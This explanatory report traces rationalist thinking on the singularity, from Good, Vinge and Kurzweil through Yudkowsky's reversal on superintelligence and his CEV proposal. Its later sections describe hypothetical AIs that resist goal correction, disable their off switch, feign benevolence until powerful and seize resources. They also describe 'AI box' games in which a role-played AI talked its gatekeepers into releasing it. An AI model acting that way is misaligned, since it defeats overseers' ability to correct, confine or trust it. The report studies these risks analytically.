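# Rationalist writing on the singularity and on whether advanced AI will be good for humanity

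## What "the singularity" means and who the rationalists are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops giving finite values, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a break in history beyond which ordinary forecasting fails. Self-described rationalists, whose movement formed around a handful of blogs, have been asking since the mid-2000s whether it would be good for people if machines became smarter than them.

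The answer depends partly on what "the singularity" means, and people have used the term for quite different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist movement's founding writer, at first wanted the singularity as soon as possible and later came to fear it. In a September 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that grew up around his work, he identified three schools of thought about the singularity and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

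### Three schools

The school of accelerating change holds that technological change speeds up because each technology supplies tools for making the next. On this view, people are wrong to expect the next fifty years to bring about as much change as the last fifty. The strong claim is that the pace rises along smooth curves, regular enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Its chief advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

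Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. After a century of steady doubling, the rate would be 2^10, or 1,024, times as high, and the century would have produced about 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate. Kurzweil's own figure is about 20,000 years, because he thinks the doubling is itself speeding up.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as the steep part of this curve, a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it before the middle of this century. In his account, growth stays finite throughout and looks like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the Singularity itself in 2045.

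The predicted dates depend on the curves being right. A LessWrong reviewer, in *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, suspected that Kurzweil had picked his examples selectively, since plenty of technologies have not followed the law. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and a chart of hardware prices is little help with that. Much of the argument also depends on moving from computing speed per dollar, which can be measured, to "progress" in general, which has no unit.

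Yudkowsky named the second school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its advocate is Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, and Yudkowsky says it uses "singularity" in its original sense. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, cared less about the pace of change than about its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four routes to it: a computer, a network that "wakes up", an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, or an improved biological brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

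After that, prediction fails. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knowing where it will move requires playing chess at its level, just as knowing what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. The strong claim is therefore that the future beyond such minds is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge was less strict. He wrote of "an opaque wall across the future" but then described several things that might lie behind it, including human extinction, a world that keeps human-like minds as components of larger systems, and a golden age of near-immortality.

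*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the intelligence explosion its name. I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but Chalmers leaves it out when he cites the same passage. Much rationalist writing about AI concerns whether anyone can meet the condition.

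Good's loop is the core claim, and by itself it implies little about speed. Yudkowsky defended the strong claim that each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 more, a single improvement would start a chain that adds up to about ten improvements, including the first, and then dies out. If the average were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would bring more than a hundred.

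Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Faster thinking is not necessarily better, however. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

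The core claims of the three schools are compatible, but their strong claims conflict over what happens after superhuman AI arrives. Extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, through that arrival and on to 2099 contradicts the event horizon claim that nobody can forecast the period. It also contradicts the explosion claim that progress will depart from the old curve once faster minds take over the design work. Kurzweil recognized the first conflict and defended forecasting. In the 1980s he had found it difficult to look past the arrival of superhuman machines, but by 2001 he held that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life afterwards. Vinge was consistent because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when superhuman AI would arrive.

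That disagreement matters to the question of whether smarter machines would be good for people. If the event horizon is literally true, nobody can answer that question, and neither hope nor fear has any basis. But a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. Most arguments about good and bad outcomes are predictions of that kind, about what a very capable system with certain goals would eventually bring about, however it did so.

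### The rationalists

Of the three meanings of "singularity", LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the rationalist movement, broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion, according to its wiki. EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry describes the rationalists as a social and intellectual community interested in Bayesian epistemology, cognitive bias and existential risk. They have little to do with the seventeenth-century philosophers who share their name. Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Cognitive biases are the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement, and existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, so opinions about it rest heavily on judgement, and someone who distrusts untrained judgement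 has a reason to study both reasoning and existential risk.

The movement began publicly in November 2006 with Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's essays there, which readers call the Sequences, became the movement's shared reading. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, those posts became the starting material for LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing as a genre, names Scott Alexander, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among the forum's top writers who soon started their own blogs. Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, opened in 2013 and drew much of the community's attention. Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, opened in January 2021.

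The rationalists share many members with two other movements, transhumanism and effective altruism. Transhumanists want to use technology to push human bodies and minds past their present limits, and some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4, a transhumanist mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and many of them count AI among the most important causes. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or about 22 per cent, identified as effective altruists. In surveys of effective altruists, the share who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong fell from 31 per cent in 2014 to 8 per cent in 2020.

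No one has convincingly defined who counts as a rationalist. When Alexander drew a joke map of the community, *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*, he admitted that his choices from the larger sites were mostly random and depended on whom he knew. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019), he referred readers who wanted bigger claims than his to LessWrong, AI safety groups, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the movement's techniques. He added that he was not distancing himself from the rationalists. Others call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist" but still argue with rationalists. The Alignment Forum's *Rationalist movement* page carries a notice that it was last properly edited in December 2017 and may no longer fit.

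In this report, a rationalist is someone who writes on these sites or whose views developed through argument with people who do. Kurzweil and Vinge contributed ideas from outside the group. Rationalists don't all agree about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, shared a blog but disagreed about how an intelligence explosion would go.

### Four questions, and the terms they need

"Is it good for people?" contains several disputes that people can settle separately:

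1. Will machines become smarter than people?
2. How fast will it happen?
3. Is a good outcome the default?
4. What should anyone do about it?

Two thresholds matter to whether the singularity will happen. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. The boundary is unclear, because a machine can outdo most mathematicians and still fail at something easy, and writers disagree about when the label applies. *Superintelligence* is well beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Chalmers suggests defining it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

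Chalmers also turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises, which critics can dispute separately. The first is that there will be AI of at least ordinary human level. The second is that, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step, and by "soon" he means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

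Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. A critic can deny that the brain is a machine or argue that emulating it will remain out of reach. Objecting that the emulation would lack consciousness does not refute the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system that acts superintelligently would change the world whether or not it is conscious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

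Rationalists call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the *takeoff*. Its speed matters because people would have time to notice and correct mistakes if it lasted years, but might not if it lasted days.

The third question is about *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, intend. Makers and humanity may want different things, so a system could be aligned with one and not the other. If alignment is easy, or if intelligence brings good values with it, a good outcome is the default. If alignment is hard, people must work out how to build Good's docile machine before they build one that isn't docile.

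I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had each answered all four questions before LessWrong existed, and their answers show that people can agree on the first and still disagree on much of the rest.

| | Will it happen? | How fast? | Good by default? | What to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | More likely than not before 2000 | An "explosion", with no timetable | Yes, if the machine is docile | Build it early, because human survival depends on it |
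| Vinge | If it can happen, it will | Posthuman era perhaps within days or months | No; extinction is possible and may not be the worst case | Bans and confinement would fail; try to set better starting conditions |
| Kurzweil | Yes, on present trends | A continuous curve that will look like a break | Largely; civilisation stays human as people merge with machines | Do not give the technology up |

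Rationalists often summarise their answers in one figure, *P(doom)*, which is a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The figure is convenient, but people with quite different beliefs can arrive at the same one. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does, has a P(doom) of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Someone who puts its arrival at 90 per cent and the chance of disaster after that at one in nine also has a P(doom) of 10 per cent. The first person would learn most from evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, and the second from evidence about whether people can control it.

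## From hurrying the singularity to fearing it, 1996 to 2003

In the 1990s, transhumanists argued about the future on a mailing list called Extropians. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced there two essays he had put on the web. In the message, *Sites* (1996), he recommended them to every human on the planet. One was "Algernon's Law", a guide to enhancing human intelligence that started from the claim that any simple improvement to the mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The other was "Staring into the Singularity".

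Yudkowsky described the second essay as an attempt to show how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human mind would be, and how futile it is to discuss life after one appears. This is the strong form of the event horizon view, which he got from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading that human history would reach a place where extrapolation breaks down. He agreed at once, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." The second essay opens with the speed explosion that Solomonoff had described, in lines that Papworth quoted on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005).

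In the announcement, Yudkowsky also told his readers, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called this instruction the "Interim Meaning of Life".

### The argument for haste

It is odd to call the far side of the singularity unknowable and then urge everyone towards it. Yudkowsky's defence, which he set out at length in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), was that people's ignorance about what matters is itself the reason to go. The argument runs roughly as follows:

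1. Either nothing has any value, or something does.
2. If nothing does, no choice is worse than any other, so this possibility gives no reason for or against anything.
3. If something does, people do not know what it is, but a superintelligence could find out.
4. Once it knew, it would act on what it knew.
5. So the best thing anyone can do is help to build a superintelligence, and soon.

The second step uses expected value. Let *p* be the probability that nothing has value, and let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions if something does. Both actions have zero value if nothing does, so their expected values are (1 − *p*) × V(a) and (1 − *p*) × V(b), and the difference is (1 − *p*) × (V(a) − V(b)). Raising *p* from 0 to 0.9 shrinks this difference to a tenth, but the better action stays better for any *p* below 1. Yudkowsky gave a meaningless universe a "moderate" probability and declined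 to worry about it while that probability was below 100 per cent.

The argument is sound until the fourth step, because an AI could learn what is good without doing it. Yudkowsky's answer was that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He reasoned that an AI that rewrites itself will re-examine its goals many times, and that a goal with nothing to justify it must survive every examination, because once dropped it will not come back. As a precedent, he cited the long tradition of clever humans replacing the goals that evolution gave them with their own. He put the chance at 85 per cent that there is some level of intelligence beyond which justified goals are certain to win, at least in any AI that humans could design. His list of possible futures included one in which superintelligences keep arbitrary goals, perhaps even goals that humans had programmed into them, but he rated it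 "very slightly plausible" and warned readers not to try it.

Yudkowsky also needed the machine to become intelligent enough to discover the truth. Max More, a leading Extropian, accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. Yudkowsky answered with an early version of his chain-reaction argument, in which a program gets more intelligence out of the same hardware by writing more efficient code for itself. He called the level at which these gains start to sustain themselves the Transcend Point. He guessed that the program would stall early, before it understood its own architecture, and would then rapidly pass human level. But he conceded to More that an AI might stay at human level for a while, ten years at most.

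In 1996 Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligences would be ethical, and he concluded that he would live and become one. By September 1998 he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He accepted this prospect, writing that every earlier generation had died and that it might not be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He said his commitment to the singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the dark outcomes moved between 0 and 90 per cent.

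This conclusion is repellent, but it follows from the premises. If a superintelligence knows what is right and does it, then whatever it does to people is right, including killing them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, as Yudkowsky eventually did.

But the premises do not support the word "soon". A superintelligence that arrives in 2060 would find the same moral truths as one that arrives in 2010. Hurrying only prevents losses in the years between, so the argument for it depends on waiting being dangerous.

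### The Plan to Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky argued that AI had to come before nanotechnology, meaning machinery that works atom by atom. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, probably through war, and that AI was the best candidate for a mind powerful enough to prevent that. He set a target of 2010 for finishing the project and said that 2005 would be better. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely dates, and he allowed that everything might move more slowly.

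The route began with ordinary software. Yudkowsky proposed a new programming language, Flare, and an open-source AI framework, Aicore, which volunteers would develop as they had developed Linux. Its first use would be to help programmers write and debug code. He called source code the natural domain of AI and compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. He expected companies to adopt the tools to save money, and an industry to then improve them. The improvements would feed into a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in game-playing and circuit design. The last stage, the "Last Program", would run on rented supercomputers.

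An institute would coordinate this work, starting with one or two full-time developers and growing to a couple of dozen people. Yudkowsky did not expect much from small donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large ones. He hoped for foundation grants at first and money from Silicon Valley millionaires later. Some of those millionaires did eventually donate.

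He wanted to keep the public at a distance. The easiest and safest path, he wrote, needed rich believers in Silicon Valley, chief executives who did not mind using AI, no interference from politicians, and technophobes occupied with other worries. He doubted that such a path existed, since the idea was too striking to stay within a technical minority. He therefore wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought the project should keep copies of its work offshore and be prepared to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If AI were banned completely, which he thought unlikely in the United States, the project might have to go underground, with anonymous contributors submitting encrypted code.

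The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the website Timelines, dates version 1.0 of the plan to 1 January 2000 and a notice that much of it was obsolete to 1 September. Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so that a private research team could build one without an industry behind it. He had not become more cautious. Work on Flare formally began in July 2001 and was cancelled in 2003.

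Both 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI. These dates were targets, so missing them was strictly a failure of the plan rather than of a forecast. But the deadline and the case for haste depended on a forecast that nanotechnology might produce weapons able to destroy humanity by about 2010, and that forecast was wrong.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

By the time the plan appeared, Yudkowsky had begun to gather its readers in a group separate from the Extropians. He opened a Singularitarian mailing list in March 1999. The first message on SL4 is dated 6 February 2000 in both that timeline and the same site's *Timeline of the rationality community*. SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky used to rate how startling ideas about future technology are. The list was for people who could discuss superintelligence without having to get over the shock first.

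On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Accounts of its original purpose differ slightly. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's chief executive recalls that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. But the mission in the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006, which Timelines quotes, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" suggests that the institute did not fully trust intelligence to produce morality.

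There are two ways to reconcile them. A charity files its return after the year it covers, so the wording for 2000 may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing about friendliness. Or the founders may have held both views at once and regarded friendliness as a precaution. The second explanation fits what Yudkowsky later said about himself. The 2024 account also makes the early argument look better than the documents do, because it omits his 1998 view that a more moral mind might have good reason to get rid of people.

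Yudkowsky developed the precaution in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whose first full version he released in June 2001. He set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent, and to analyse how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's. He argued that some of those differences depend on the designers' decisions. Three years earlier he had thought it wildly improbable that a superintelligence would keep the goals humans gave it, but he now treated benevolence as something engineers had to produce.

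Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. In two "AI box" experiments, in March and July 2002, he played a confined AI and talked with a volunteer gatekeeper in each. Both gatekeepers let him out. Two games with volunteers are weak evidence about real confinement, but they show that by early 2002 he took seriously the possibility of an AI that people would want to confine.

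### The change of mind

Yudkowsky described his reversal in two 2008 essays for Overcoming Bias, *My Naturalistic Awakening* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, now on the site Read the Sequences. The essays are recollections, and he admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he could not stand rereading his old writing.

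As Yudkowsky remembered it, the break came from a science-fiction story he never finished. The plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and so also forced whatever had to happen beforehand. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and with this third example he saw that all three narrow the range of possible futures to a small region. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

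Applied to AI, the idea removes the fourth step of the argument for haste. Yudkowsky now pictured a machine with a model of the world, which predicts the outcome of each available action, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. If there are moral truths and the machine discovers them, they become part of its model. It can then predict how people who believe those truths will behave, and could pass any ethics exam, but it still scores outcomes as it did before.

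Putting a minus sign in front of a machine's utility function leaves its model of the world and its planning unchanged. The machine is exactly as intelligent as before, but it now works towards everything it used to try to avoid. If intelligence were enough to produce good conduct, both versions would behave well, but nothing in either would make that happen. This argument became the core of what philosophers now call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

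The younger Yudkowsky could have replied that a machine able to rewrite itself might notice that its scores have no justification and discard them. But it would have to evaluate that change like any other, by how the results score now, and a machine that stops pursuing what it currently scores highly will usually get less of it. A moral philosopher might object that nobody truly understands a moral truth without being moved by it. That may be true of people, but the objection would matter here only if a machine needed that kind of understanding to outthink them, and predicting the consequences of actions does not seem to require it.

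Yudkowsky then looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity "pointlessly". He thought that, so far as the design was coherent at all, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as stored energy with no use and computers with no programs to run. This is probably because he had meant it to find out the purpose of existence before pursuing that purpose. Until then, it would have made sense for the AI to collect things useful for any purpose, and if there was no purpose to find, it would have kept collecting them.

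Documents from the time support much of this account but complicate the rest. Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002 and remembers it coming after he posted a draft paper on general intelligence. That order is consistent with Timelines, which records that he announced the draft on SL4 in April 2002. MIRI's own history gives only the range 2000 to 2003. But *Creating Friendly AI* and the box experiments came before the realisation, so it completed a change that had been under way for at least eighteen months. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he describes himself in 2001 as retreating one step at a time while keeping the same plan.

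The essays are less reliable on what he had failed to imagine. In 2008 he wrote that he had once thought the intelligence explosion invulnerable, and that he had not felt, at gut level, that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Yet in 1998 he had written calmly about a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race. He had also listed superintelligences with arbitrary goals among the possible futures, so neither idea was new to him in 2002. But in 1998 he thought that a superintelligence would kill everyone only for the sake of something that mattered more.

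Without that consolation, the case for racing looked different too. Yudkowsky had argued that delay would let something worse arrive first, and by 2008 he was hearing AI researchers argue that if they delayed, careless rivals would get there first. He answered that no one is "graded on a curve", because even the best project in the field can kill everybody. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten years of delay carries a 30 per cent risk of destruction by some other technology. If AI is certain to be good, hurrying is plainly right. But if a hurried AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance, hurrying gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival, while waiting gives it 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent.

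Yudkowsky responded by stopping and saying that he was not ready to write the code. He remembered this as hard to admit in a field that respected people who had working programs, or who at least claimed they needed only money. He still wanted to build a superintelligence. In an April 2003 update to SL4, he was looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on rationality, a project that seems to have grown into the Sequences. The institute kept its mission of creating a Friendly AI until 2007. The open problem had become what such a machine should try to do, and Yudkowsky proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May 2004.

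## What would make the outcome good or bad: the argument of 2004 to 2009

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky rated choosing a goal for a superintelligence as moderately hard. He thought it was harder than keeping a goal fixed while a machine rewrites its own code, but easier than designing a system whose goal doesn't accidentally wipe out the human species. That last problem is so hard only if nearly every goal an engineer might give a machine would be lethal. Yudkowsky spent much of the next five years arguing that nearly every such goal would be, mostly in the Sequences. He also wrote about what a good goal would be and what life might be like if a machine pursued it.

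### Why most goals would be dangerous

The pessimistic case starts from the idea, which Yudkowsky had accepted by 2003, that a mind's intelligence does not limit what goals it can have. Nick Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis, after the right-angled axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not limit its position on the other. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so someone can accept it and still expect good machines, provided that engineers want to make them and know how.

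The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom used it in 2003, and a year later Yudkowsky imagined a hunter-gatherer who has never seen a paperclip but would still not want anyone to build a machine that tiled the solar system with them. Paperclips stand for any goal that an AI might end up with by accident and that leaves no place for people. Two of Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to how this could happen. In one, engineers reward an AI through a button that users press when it pleases them, and the AI might fill the solar system with hardware for storing an ever larger reward total. In the other, they train an AI to make people smile, and it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

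The machine would probably keep its original goal, since it would judge any new goal by the one it already had. On his personal site, Yudkowsky compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This would help preserve the right goal, but it would also give a machine with the wrong goal a reason to stop its makers from correcting it.

Orthogonality alone would allow for a superintelligence whose goal is pointless but harmless. The case for danger also depends on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most final goals give a machine reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Suppose a paperclip machine would make a billion clips if left running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that people will switch it off before it makes any. Its expected output is 800 million clips, and disabling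 the switch raises that to a billion. The same calculation applies to a machine that makes smiley faces or proves theorems.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used it to explain why they feared indifference more than malice. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that people need scarce resources to survive, and that a superintelligence with advanced robotics could take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for something else. The paper added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would destroy it if they knew its real goal. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore be poor evidence that an AI was safe.

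This argument assumes that many AIs will come to behave as maximisers of some goal, an assumption Yudkowsky and colleagues took from Omohundro. A system that does a limited job and then stops has little use for more energy. An AI might also have a reason to seize resources but be unable to. If it is weaker than its makers, it might do better by cooperating, which is one reason rationalists have argued so much about the speed of takeoff.

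### The burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay, is Yudkowsky's best-known argument that giving the machine a better goal is harder than it looks. It describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which changes how likely different futures are by resetting time when it gets a future that its settings disfavour. In the essay's example, you are in a wheelchair and your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand language, so you hold up her photograph to identify her body and set the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body clear, which meets the setting without saving her.

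If you add the condition that she must be alive, she might arrive with a broken spine. The essay opens with an excerpt from a real attempt to close such loopholes, the Open-Source Wish Project's "Wish For Immortality 1.1", which limits disabling illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. *Value is complex and fragile*, a later introduction to the subject, illustrates the problem with a cake recipe. Nobody needs to tell a human baker to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, but a mind without the baker's background would need an endless list. Yudkowsky concluded that the only safe powerful genie is one to whom you can say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

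How likely the explosion is depends on how hard the pump pushes. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of an outcome and r(x) is the chance that the pump resets it, the chance of ending up with that outcome is proportional to P(x) × (1 − r(x)). In another invented example, a firefighter rescue has a probability of one in a hundred and a fatal explosion one in ten million. If the pump is equally likely to reset every outcome in which the mother is outside, rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the pump favours it so strongly, because it throws her further, that its chance of escaping a reset is more than 100,000 times that of the rescue. A mild push towards a badly described goal can therefore turn out well. Yudkowsky worried about superintelligence because he expected it to push very hard.

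The story is about how much information a goal must contain, though people sometimes read it as a prediction that machines will misunderstand requests. A machine that understood every word would still need a goal that made it act on what the speaker meant. Rationalists now disagree about whether language models have resolved this worry.

### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" (29 January 2009) claimed that a future not shaped by human morals, inherited in detail, would contain almost nothing of worth. He argued that losing even one part of those morals could be enough to cause this: "A single blow and all value shatters." In his main example, a mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever.

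Whether this follows depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future's worth depends on ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows the worth of some imperfect futures as a share of the best possible one.

| | If the factors multiply | If the factors add |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are perfect | 100% | 100% |
| One is at zero, the rest are perfect | 0% | 90% |
| All ten are at 0.9 | 35% | 90% |

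Leaving out one of ten equally important factors removes a tenth of the future's value if the factors add, but all of it if they multiply. If they multiply, small errors in every factor also remove most of the value. The essay's examples make multiplication plausible for some factors but don't establish it for all of them. It is hard to see, for example, what art or friendships would be worth in a future where nobody is conscious. But few people would call a future without music worthless, even though it would be poorer.

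Yudkowsky's writing suggests a mixture. In *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days before "Value is Fragile", he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He added that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. Suppose that these three factors multiply and that the other seven contribute through their average. Losing sympathy still reduces the total to zero, but losing one of the seven leaves six-sevenths, about 86 per cent. On that view, value is vulnerable mainly to the loss of those three, and an engineer who got them right would have avoided the worst outcomes.

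Even if the things people care about simply add up, an engineer who left out most of them would still get a bad outcome. Yudkowsky himself wrote human motivation as a sum in 2004, with components numbered up to 245, to make a point about AIs that follow ten commandments. If all 245 counted equally, a perfect copy of ten would capture about 4 per cent of the total. A strong optimiser would also sacrifice any amount of the other 235 for a slight gain in the ten. The fragility argument is therefore stronger against goals that people write by hand than against goals that a machine learns from people in enough detail to miss only a little.

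Some readers also objected to the boredom example. They argued that any agent has to explore, because an agent that repeats one action will miss better ones, so almost any capable machine should have boredom or something like it. Yudkowsky had anticipated this. He thought that most maximisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found, whereas humans tire of a good thing even when nothing better is available. His reply is convincing if the search ever ends, but it might not end if there are always better options to find.

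### What humanity would want if it knew more

If small differences between goals matter this much, so do differences between people's values. A superintelligence that pursued one programmer's values might make a world that most other people would hate, and it might preserve that programmer's mistakes. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they did not want to give up on building AI, because they thought the right one could help eradicate diseases, avert nuclear risks and give people richer lives.

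Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, was Yudkowsky's attempt to get those benefits without relying on anyone's list of moral principles. The idea starts with the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

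An AI would do for everyone alive, on every question that mattered, what a helpful friend does for Fred. Its inputs would be models of people's minds, perhaps taken from complete readouts of their brains, and whatever it knew about the world. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Model each person's mind in as much detail as the task requires.
2. Work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be.
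3. Let the modelled people influence one another, as real people do when they grow up together.
4. Find out where the resulting wishes agree and where they conflict or cannot be predicted.
5. Act where they agree, and leave the other choices open.

The wish to be a better person is the least familiar part of this. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI finds that Fred really hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

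Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what humanity wants to replace it with. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Until then, he imagined the AI providing "emergency first aid" and perhaps a few background rules that people could learn and use, much as they use the laws of nature. He didn't want the AI to arrange the details of anyone's life.

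Only human volitions count at the start. An extrapolated majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round, but until then chimpanzees, and any future digital minds, would depend on human sympathy. Anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right has a reason to object.

### When people's wishes conflict

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted objections to carry more weight than proposals. In his example, people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it should probably not fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

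Within two days of writing these rules, he had partly changed his mind. He now thought a large enough agreement should allow the whole procedure to be rewritten, because removing an initial requirement to compromise might itself take a compromise. He left both versions in the paper. He also accepted that humanity might want nothing in particular, and if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to stop and call a programmer or shut itself down.

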